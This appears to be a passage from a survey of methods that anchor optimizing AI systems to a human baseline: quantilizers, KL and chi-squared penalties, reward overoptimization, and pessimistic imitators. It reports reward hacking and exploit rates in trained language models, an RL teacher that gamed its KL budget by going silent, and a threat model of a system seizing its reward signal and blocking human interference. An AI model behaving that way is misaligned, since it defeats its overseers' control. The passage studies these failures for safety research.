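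To exploit a heavy tail, a system picks a very high error level t and makes errors above t occur with probability a/t, for some fixed a. This raises the average proxy score by roughly a or more, because errors of at least t with probability a/t contribute at least a to the average. As t increases, these errors become rarer and the system's KL divergence from the baseline falls towards zero.

Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t² under the baseline. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion choices. A system that raises that rate to once in 10,000, and otherwise follows the baseline, adds at least 100 points to its average proxy score with a KL divergence from the baseline of only about 0.0017. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.06.

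In this example the system gains almost no true value, because it behaves exactly as people would in 9,999 choices out of 10,000. If the extreme errors are disasters, it also makes them 100 million times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times as likely. The chi-squared divergence would be about 10,000, so a penalty on it would also strongly discourage this strategy.

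The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence, a system's score and divergence will more likely both grow, which could still increase true value. They expect worse results when training holds the divergence at a target. The system can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and keep its divergence at the target by giving worse ordinary answers.

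Heavy-tailed proxy errors also reduce the benefit of quantilizing, even though its limit on probability ratios still holds. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a system that accepts any option with a proxy score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of accepted options returns to the baseline average as the threshold rises.

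Suppose half of all options are worth +1 and half −1, and 1% of options, good and bad alike, get enormous spurious bonuses of varying size. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 averages a true value of 0.98, because only 2% of its choices are options with spurious bonuses. The average falls to 0.90 with q = 0.1 and 0.50 with q = 0.02. With q = 0.01, it picks only options with spurious bonuses and averages about zero, no better than imitation.

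Stronger optimization keeps helping when errors have light tails and are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if true value has no ceiling, it can then grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But independence matters as much as light tails. In one of their examples, true value follows a normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors only for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have light tails, yet the true value of the highest-scoring options tends towards zero, because very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors.

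Dependence between the error and the true value can also make results worse than the baseline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case where errors have the same average and variance at every level of true value, but the heaviest tails occur among the worst options. Selecting for higher scores then lowers the average true value without limit. They also argue that heavy-tailed errors are likely when an algorithm changes the environment it measures, as a recommendation system does when it changes its users' preferences. A superintelligence that shaped a century would change its environment far more, so builders shouldn't count on light tails.

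Tests of current reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers, are somewhat reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models on up to 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed in most tests, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13, so this exploit wasn't worthwhile. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores don't prove that errors are independent of true value.

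Builders can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits and losses really have heavy tails. With capped rewards, the system would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### A guarantee from correlation

Builders who can't limit a proxy's errors directly may still know that the proxy tracks true value fairly well across ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. They assume that proxy and true value have a correlation of r under a base policy, which could be human driving or an ordinary medical treatment. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

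true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)).

The proof splits the proxy into a part that varies with true value and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average remainder only by making some behaviour more common, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much more common. Subtracting the largest possible increase in the average remainder from the proxy gain leaves the part of the gain that must come from true value.

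The guarantee holds for errors in either direction, whether or not they are independent of true value. For a quantilizer with normally distributed proxy scores, it gives the following results.

| q | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 1.27 |

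With a correlation of 0.9, selecting the top fifth gives a better guarantee than selecting the top tenth, and selecting the top hundredth gives no protection. If the correlation is below about 0.6, no quantilizer gets a positive guarantee in this example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting less than the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99. Their warning is stricter because they ask whether a higher score still indicates a better option within the selected group, while this guarantee compares the group's average with the baseline.

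The builders still have to know r, and they may misestimate it from a sample. Suppose true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is perfect except for one world in a million, whose value it overstates by 100. The correlation is then about 0.995. But a sample of 10,000 worlds has a 99% chance of missing that world, in which case the builders would conclude that the correlation is exactly 1 and see no reason to limit optimization. The guarantee doesn't apply if errors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite.

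Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare how often policies reach each situation and take each action there, instead of only the probabilities of actions in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin than usual changed a policy's actions little but eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

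They tested the penalties on traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato-watering simulations like those that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used. In a fifth task, they trained a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from human comparisons of answers and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A small reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for true value. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

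| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
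| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every system did worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty improved results on every task, while a KL penalty on actions left the pandemic and diabetes results almost unchanged. For language models that write a single answer, comparing situations makes no difference, so the small improvement there comes from using chi-squared instead of KL divergence.

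Staying close to the base policy sacrificed much more improvement in some environments than in others. With the chi-squared penalty, policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and diabetes treatment, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. The figures for all the penalties are favourable, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at whichever strength they tried that gave the highest true reward. Builders without access to true reward would have to choose the strength another way. The larger reward model was also an imperfect measure, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that strong enough optimization could exploit it.

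### Finding the point where selection starts to hurt

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized language models against learned rewards and tracked a separate measure of true reward. True reward rose as the model moved away from its starting point, then fell once the KL divergence became too large, which is the pattern the theory predicts. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those reward models depended on true quality, because independent light-tailed errors wouldn't have produced the fall.

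In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. They prove that, as n grows, expected true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, more samples will never make it rise again.

Suppose a proxy ranks answers from 0 to 1, and each answer's true value equals its rank, except that the top 1% are worthless exploits. A random answer is worth 0.49 on average. The answer the proxy ranks highest out of ten is worth 0.81 on average, the highest out of 100 is worth 0.36, and the highest out of 1,000 is almost always worthless. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks at random from the top 10% of answers, averages 0.85, slightly more than the best of ten.

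Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to choose n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to calculate where the curve peaks. They also propose drawing a random number of answers, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. This comes very close to the ideal result of a KL penalty when proxy scores are uniformly distributed. It also limits the probability ratio to the average number of answers drawn.

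A fixed n may still be too large for one question and too small for another. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to the spread of scores on each question. Its analysis favours bold selection when few answers score near the top, because a cautious rule would seldom choose the rare excellent answer. It favours caution when many answers crowd near the top. Hsu and colleagues call this crowded case heavy-tailed, whereas Kwa and colleagues use that term for extreme errors. The adaptive method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests across a range of models.

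The cautious rule in the comparison comes from a chi-squared penalty and weights each answer in proportion to its score, so an answer that scores 1 gets twice the weight of one that scores 0.5. Under a KL penalty the weights are exponential, and at a typical setting the first answer could get about 150 times the weight of the second. The proportional rule therefore stays much closer to the baseline when a high score may be an error.

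Using several proxies can also help, but only if they fail in different ways. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines the scores of several models and adjusts each model's weight using a small set of answers with known true rewards. A model that is usually wrong can get a negative weight. Under the paper's formula for yes-or-no questions, ten models that are each right 84% of the time can together be right 99.9% of the time if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten models reach only 91%, and no number of models can exceed about 92%.

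HedgeTune and the weighting method of Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino both need some answers whose true value is known. A company can get these by checking a few hundred solutions to math problems. Nobody can check the true value of whole centuries, so builders choosing among worlds would have to set the strength of selection without knowing when stronger selection starts to lower true value.

### Whether current training still uses an anchor

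The KL penalty remains a standard part of RLHF. It usually keeps the system close to a language model already trained on human demonstrations, so the baseline is an imitator of people rather than people themselves. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) say the penalty is widely adopted and effective against exploitation of the reward model, but that it restricts improvement too much. In May 2026, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino described KL-penalized reward maximization as common to many reinforcement learning methods.

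It is less clear whether developers use a KL penalty for reasoning models, which they train partly on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes a KL penalty in its objective for RLHF, but describes training on checkable answers as optimizing the model against the checker, without mentioning a penalty. This doesn't establish that developers have stopped using one, and practice may differ between companies. Some training algorithms also limit how much a model can change in one update. This makes training more stable but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

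An anchor could matter even when a program checks the answers, because the program may check too little. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a test where a model must produce a string of 12 digits, but the checker looks only at the last two. A wrong answer with the right ending gets the same reward as a correct one. Suppose a starting model is correct 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer that passes 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. A quantilizer that selects only passing answers will be correct 75% of the time, however small q becomes, because it chooses among tied answers in their original proportions. The exact optimum under a KL penalty also preserves these proportions. Training without an anchor need not preserve them, and may drift towards wrong answers that pass if those are easier to produce.

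How much harm an anchor prevents depends on how common exploits are to begin with. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that exploitative answers fell far outside the starting model's usual range. If exploits are that unusual, staying close to the starting model should exclude most of them. However, they measured distance using their own reward model's internal representation of the answers, and another measure might not separate exploits as clearly.

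*Countdown-Code* (2026) found exploits that were already fairly common before training. Researchers trained models on a task where cheating was possible, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of exploit-like solutions rose from 3% to 38%. If a proxy favoured the exploits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 based on the original model could still raise their rate to 30%. If the proxy scored exploits and honest solutions equally, the exploits' share of passing solutions would not change.

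## Whether a learned model of human choice can stand in for humans

Nobody has the true human baseline. Developers have records of what people did and a model trained to imitate them, so they can only measure how far a system moves from that model. Limiting that distance protects people only if the model also assigns low probability to whatever people would avoid.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that imitators fail this test in unfamiliar situations. A careful imitator is uncertain what a person would do there, so it has to give some probability to acts that no person would take. An optimizer can then build a plan from those acts.

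### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Suppose grid operators never disable a certain alarm, but an imitator gives them a 1% chance of doing so. The imitator is excellent by the usual standard of training, because the KL divergence of the operators from the imitator is only 0.01 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the operators, because it sometimes disables the alarm and they never do.

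Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome example like this one to prove that the system can be infinitely far from the human, however close both are to the imitator. An optimizer can also widen the gap while staying close to the imitator. If its reward favours disabling the alarm, it can raise the probability of doing so from 1% to 10% with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.14 nats.

The problem arises because training and the safety limit use KL divergence in opposite directions. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving low probability to something people did, but only lightly for spreading a little probability over things they never do. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues observe in *Interactions with other approaches* that language models trained only to predict text therefore produce a wide variety of outputs, including some that no human would say.

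A quantilizer has the same weakness in a milder form. With q = 0.1, it can take an action at most ten times as often as the imitator would. The operators never disable the alarm, but the imitator does 1% of the time, so the quantilizer could disable it up to 10% of the time. Carey's reason for expecting a small average hidden loss applies to an imitator only where it has learned how people behave.

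### What a careful imitator can't rule out

With better training, an imitator would learn more about operators and give less than 1% probability to disabling the alarm. However, the paper's main theorem shows that some of this probability remains even in an ideal imitator.

Cohen and colleagues model the imitator as Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction over every computable explanation of the data. It favours short explanations by giving a program n bits long a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Let ξ be this imitator, h the history so far, and U the utility function the system maximizes, which serves as the proxy. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

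The theorem says that there is a constant d for which the following holds for every U and E. Choose any target v below the highest expected utility that ξ predicts the system could achieve. Then some policy π has an expected utility above v, and its KL divergence from the imitator over all its remaining actions satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) bits.

The constant d covers a small amount of code for searching through plans. K(U) is small if the system adds up its rewards, and K(E) is small if the new event is easy to describe. The last term is the length of a number that determines when the search stops, and a suitable choice of v can keep that number short. Nothing on the right-hand side depends directly on how the humans behaved, how many of their actions the imitator observed, or how long the system will run.

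The proof starts with any program the imitator considers as an explanation of human behaviour. We can write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with expected utility above v and follows it. The second program is less than Δ bits longer than the first, where Δ is the right-hand side of the inequality. Its prior probability is therefore more than 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

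Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data cannot favor the first over the second. The same argument applies to every program, so the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the hypothesis that people will start maximizing U once E happens. The imitator must then give every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to the imitator's therefore never exceeds Δ bits, and neither does its average under π, which is the KL divergence.

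Suppose Δ is 30 bits, and the imitator gives the courses of action that π would take a total probability of about one in a billion. A KL limit of 30 bits lets the system always follow π. Even a one-bit limit lets it follow π about 3% of the time and copy the imitator otherwise. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 also has a KL divergence of one bit, but it can raise the total probability of those courses of action only to about two in a billion. The theorem is therefore much more damaging to a KL limit than to a limit on probability ratios.

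The theorem describes a danger only if the near-maximal scores that a KL limit allows require something terrible. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable system whose utility is its total reward, because it could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering.

#### Why more data helps so slowly

With more records of human behaviour, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so K(E) rises and a KL limit becomes somewhat more effective. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of observations. One reason is that reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, are very easy to describe.

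The paper compares the simplest new event in a person's last month of life with the simplest one in their second month. New events become harder to describe with age, but they keep happening. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets. A system can also copy the imitator until something new happens, which uses none of its KL allowance, and then use the whole allowance.

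This result guarantees only that simple new events will eventually occur, and time step 10¹⁰⁰ won't arrive this century. The practical danger depends on how often such events occur while the system is running, which can't be determined from the theorem. A superintelligence that steered events for a century would probably encounter many, since it would cause much of what was new.

Other measures of distance, such as total variation distance, can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 1%, a system could move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring act, even if the imitator were perfect and no human would ever choose that act. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any act to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

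### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They set up conversations in which Mixtral played a student and a system trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Mixtral without the reinforcement learning also served as the baseline for the teacher.

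The teacher had a fixed KL budget for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. The researchers first tried the usual penalty on each token, but once the teacher found a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, so they built a network that could not exceed its total budget. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

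With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silence was unlikely at first, so the teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the baseline predicted more silence, so each further empty turn used almost none of the budget. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, it could not force the conversation into silence, but it used nearly all its budget trying and partly succeeded.

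GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and 20 nats | Baseline, 88.7% | Baseline, 96.0% |
| Baseline and 10 nats | Baseline, 84.7% | Baseline, 71.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without increasing the total budget, which halved the average budget per token. Empty turns remained about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A small average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because a system can diverge once to change the direction of a conversation and then follow the baseline's predictions.

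This finding bears on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, which suggests that training methods that limit changes in a model's action probabilities may make it less likely to find bizarre ways of scoring well. A commenter doubts that a KL penalty restrains long-term plans much. The commenter thinks it works mainly on single sentences, so a model could write natural, well-argued paragraphs that lead to an egregious exploit.

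The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can exploit an imitator's willingness to continue simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues also argue that the behaviour was unlike a human's. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no record of real teachers to check it against.

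An essential step in the theorem is that high-scoring policies are simple because they are optimal. The experiment does not test this, because silence is simple whatever the reward is. The researchers also did not vary the amount of training data or introduce unprecedented events, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor. The simulated student may have made the exploit easier, since Mixtral wrote the student's lines with very little randomness and a real student might have objected to the silence. The result was a worse conversation, which is far less severe than the catastrophe the theory describes.

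### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair is to replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its candidate models of the human. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability, a human acts instead of the imitator.

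Suppose three equally credible models predict how an operator will respond to an alarm.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the load | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Reroute power | 30% | 38% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 2% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Ask the operator | – | – | – | – | 15% |

An optimizer anchored to the average could amplify the 4% chance of disabling the alarm, but one anchored to the pessimistic imitator could not, because that imitator assigns the action zero probability. When the imitator asks, the operator decides, and the answer helps the imitator learn which model is right.

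The guarantee requires the true model of the human to stay among the leading candidates. A model is a leading candidate if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of all models at least as likely, including itself. If the true model starts with probability w, it remains a leading candidate forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%.

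The pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, as long as the true model is included. Cohen and colleagues show that a system's KL divergence from the human therefore can't exceed its KL divergence from the imitator. A system that stays within a finite KL limit won't take any action the human would never take. The same inequality restores the quantilizer's guarantee, because ten times the pessimistic probability is at most ten times the human one. The quantilizer can still find enough options as long as the pessimistic probabilities of acting without help add up to at least q.

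#### What the repair costs

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. Requests could still continue forever. For instance, a system that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate models of the agent, and a client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. This was far better than the theorem guarantees. With the simulation's values, the theorem's upper bound on the total of cubed probabilities is about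 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the total could not have exceeded 32,768 even if the imitator had asked at every time step.

The simulation was easier than a real case because the true travel agent was among the candidates. No computer model of a real person will be exactly right, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda leave open how well the method works when the best candidate is only approximately right. The builders must also estimate w to choose α. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model. A smaller α is safer but leads to more requests.

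Nobody had a practical way to build a pessimistic imitator for a large model when the 2024 paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the leading candidates, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Several language models trained on similar text might all give some probability to the same inhuman act, and the minimum across them would then be above zero.

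Relying on human help is a particular problem when the baseline covers whole worlds. An imitator with only a 1% chance of asking for help at each decision would have about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 decisions without it, so it could assign almost no probability to any complete century. The system would have to return to people repeatedly rather than choose a century and carry it out, and people would have to act well in the unfamiliar situations that caused the requests. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to people limits ability, and aim for a system that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

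### Designs since 2025

One way to make pessimism practical is to compare the outputs of existing models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks one of several models at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability that depends on how far the models' distributions overlap. If the algorithm has accepted nothing after a set number of attempts, it gives no answer. Builders choose the number of models they assume to be safe and the number of attempts to allow. Lowering either number makes the output safer, but the algorithm more often gives no answer.

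A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the group's decision. It describes consensus sampling as requiring more safe models than unsafe ones. This requirement replaces the pessimistic imitator's assumption that the true human is among the candidates. It may be easier to meet when separate teams build the models, but it would fail if most of them shared a fault.

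*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a design that maximizes reward at most times and uses human judgment mainly in new situations. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, much to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% predicted chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger a takeover. The mentor also takes over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it.

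The design uses the same open-mindedness about new situations that makes the ordinary imitator fail. If L is large enough, the optimizing part won't be the first to cause a given simple event, as with Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. Both guarantees are stronger than the earlier agent's, and the design is simpler.

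The required L and the theorem's upper bound on how often the mentor must take over for safety both double with each extra bit needed to describe the event, so protection against complicated disasters may require many more takeovers. The agent is uncomputable, and it could create a successor without the same restraint, which the mentor might be unable to stop. Like the earlier agent, it avoids good novelties along with bad ones and has no special protection against harms that have happened before.

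### When AI systems wrote some of the records

An imitator learns the behaviour of whoever produced its data. If AI systems produced some of that data, the baseline becomes a mixture of human and AI behaviour, and a system can stay close to it while doing things that only AI systems do.

The silent teacher is an example of how this could weaken an anchor. At a probability of one in 22,000, a system needs a budget of about 10 nats to make silence certain. Suppose transcripts from silent teachers then make up 1% of the conversations used to train a new imitator. If the new imitator reproduces that share, the required budget falls to about 4.6 nats. The imitator would accurately predict its training data, in which 1% of the teachers were silent, but it would no longer describe human teachers.

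Selection can also increase the share of AI-written options. Suppose AI systems wrote 10% of the options in the baseline, and these were five times as likely as human-written ones to score in the top tenth. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then choose an AI-written option about 36% of the time. This could be harmless if those options scored well because they were better. But if the AI systems had learned to exploit a similar proxy, the higher scores could indicate larger hidden losses.

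Hubinger and colleagues warn that training a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to imitate AI systems instead of people. It can also produce self-fulfilling prophecies, because the model's predictions help create the data it is supposed to predict. Several predictions could each prove correct once the model had made them, so human behaviour would no longer determine which baseline the builders got.

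Builders could train the imitator only on text from before AI writing became common. Its training data would then cover less about recent events, so it would face more unfamiliar situations, where its predictions are least reliable. They could instead label each text by author and ask only for predictions of human authors, but many people now write with help from AI systems, and some AI text is published under a person's name. A pessimistic imitator gets cleaner data from the person who answers its requests, provided that this person doesn't pass the question to another AI system. Ebtekar and Cohen allow trusted AI systems to serve as mentors, but with such a mentor, their guarantee compares the agent with another AI system instead of a human.

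## Whether the limit survives many decisions and a moving baseline

A quantilizer's limit applies to one selection from the baseline, but a century involves a huge number of decisions. A system that makes them one at a time, with a fresh limit for each, can end up far from anything people would have done.

### How small increases multiply

Suppose grid operators review a safety threshold once a year for twenty years. Each time, they are equally likely to loosen or tighten it slightly, and a catastrophic blackout follows only if they loosen it all twenty times. The chance of that is about one in a million. Now suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes each decision instead, and its proxy scores loosening higher. It loosens the threshold every time, so the blackout is certain. The quantilizer only doubles the probability of loosening at each review, but over twenty reviews this multiplies the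 probability of the blackout by 2²⁰, or about one million.

If the builders instead apply a single limit of q = 0.1 to the whole twenty years, the chance of a blackout is at most about one in 100,000. Spread evenly across the decisions, this limit allows each one a probability ratio of only about 1.12. A quantilizer that made the decisions separately would need q of about 0.89, so it could discard just the lowest-scoring 11% of options at each review. With 1,000 decisions, it could discard only about 0.2% at each one.

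Separate limits are much safer when harms add up. If each loosening caused one minor outage and nothing else, the operators would cause ten outages on average and the quantilizer twenty, so the harm would only double. The million-fold increase occurs because the blackout depends on a combination of decisions.

A single limit on the whole future also loses most of the benefit when there are many independent decisions. Suppose each decision has a better and a worse option, people choose each half the time, and the proxy always ranks them correctly. Over twenty decisions, people choose the better option ten times on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each decision chooses it all twenty times, while one with q = 0.1 over complete histories chooses it 13.9 times on average. Over 1,000 decisions, the averages are 500 for people, 1,000 for the quantilizer applied to each decision, and about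 528 for the one applied to complete histories.

Compounding would therefore also make such a system useful for tasks beyond human reach. Curing a disease might take a hundred unusually good steps in a row. If each step came from the best 1% of what people would do, the combined probability ratio could reach 10²⁰⁰. Any limit that kept the whole plan close to human conduct would rule this out.

A single decision can also remove the limit from all later ones. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid handing its work to a maximizer if such a handover would be bizarre under the baseline. But suppose people would make such a handover once in ten million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so ten times as often. Over 100,000 decisions, its chance of at least one handover would be nearly 10%, compared with 1% for people.

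### Counting bits of choice

Another way to measure a quantilizer's freedom is to compare it with a maximizer that can communicate only a few bits, each a yes-or-no choice. The maximizer can only pick a plan by giving its position on a list drawn at random from the human baseline, so with n bits it can choose among 2ⁿ plans. This is the same as taking the best of 2ⁿ samples, which makes no plan more than 2ⁿ times as likely as it is under the baseline.

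We can also convert a quantilizer's q into bits of choice. If we go down the list until we find a plan from the top fraction q, we look at 1/q plans on average. Naming that plan's position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a small constant. Ignoring the constant, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 has about one bit of choice, and one with q = 0.1 has about 3.3. If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 1.75, and a maximizer with four bits, which picks the best of sixteen plans, averages 1.77.

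Critics can use this near-equivalence to argue against quantilizers. Researchers have long considered confining a superintelligence to a narrow output channel, and many doubt that this would make it safe. If a quantilizer is nearly equivalent to such a system, it should have the same weakness, since even a few well-placed bits can matter greatly, as when one bit tells an undecided leader whether to start a war.

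However, the baseline determines what those bits can select. Making an event with baseline probability p certain takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a decision on which people are evenly divided takes one bit and a one-in-a-million event takes about twenty. With 3.3 bits, a quantilizer can raise the chance of the one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000. It could easily select the leader's war, because people were already likely to start it.

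This reply depends on having a human baseline. If the baseline were random motor commands to a robot, almost every sample would be useless twitching. Builders would need a tiny q to get any useful work, and the system would then have enough bits to specify a dangerous plan. If the baseline is people operating the robot by remote control, a few bits are enough to select a competent plan.

The bits also add up across decisions. In the blackout example, twenty reviews at one bit each provide the twenty bits needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain. Builders could prevent this by limiting the total. If the limit were 3.3 bits for all twenty reviews, the system could use about 0.17 bits on each, or use more on the reviews that matter most and less on the rest.

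The equivalence covers only which plan the system selects. A maximizer trying to make the best use of its few bits might also look for another way to affect the world, such as disturbing the memory of a nearby computer. A program that only draws plans, scores them and picks one at random has less reason to look for one.

### Limiting how often the system reaches each situation

Compounding is also why Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the situations a system reaches, not only changes in its actions. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is equally likely to rise or fall by one unit at each step under ordinary treatment. A system that makes it rise 55% of the time multiplies the probability of any single step by at most 1.1. But after 1,000 steps, the patient's blood sugar is 100 units higher on average. About half of patients would have a rise at least that large under the system, compared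 with fewer than one in 1,000 under ordinary treatment.

The diabetes results separate the effect of comparing situations from the effect of the choice of divergence. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand.

| True reward (thousands) | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing actions | −73.4 | −74.8 |
| Comparing situations and actions | −48.9 | −47.6 |

Almost all the improvement came from comparing situations, and the choice of divergence made little difference. But there is no simple formula for how often a policy reaches each situation, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate the probability ratios, so the penalty is only as reliable as that network.

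#### Quantilal control

AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy designed quantilal control to extend the quantilizer's guarantee to a series of decisions. It applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves among finitely many situations and the chance of each next situation depends only on the current situation and action. Each situation has a proxy reward and may also have a hidden loss. Both add up over time, usually with less weight on later steps. The builders know only that the average hidden loss under the human policy is at most k.

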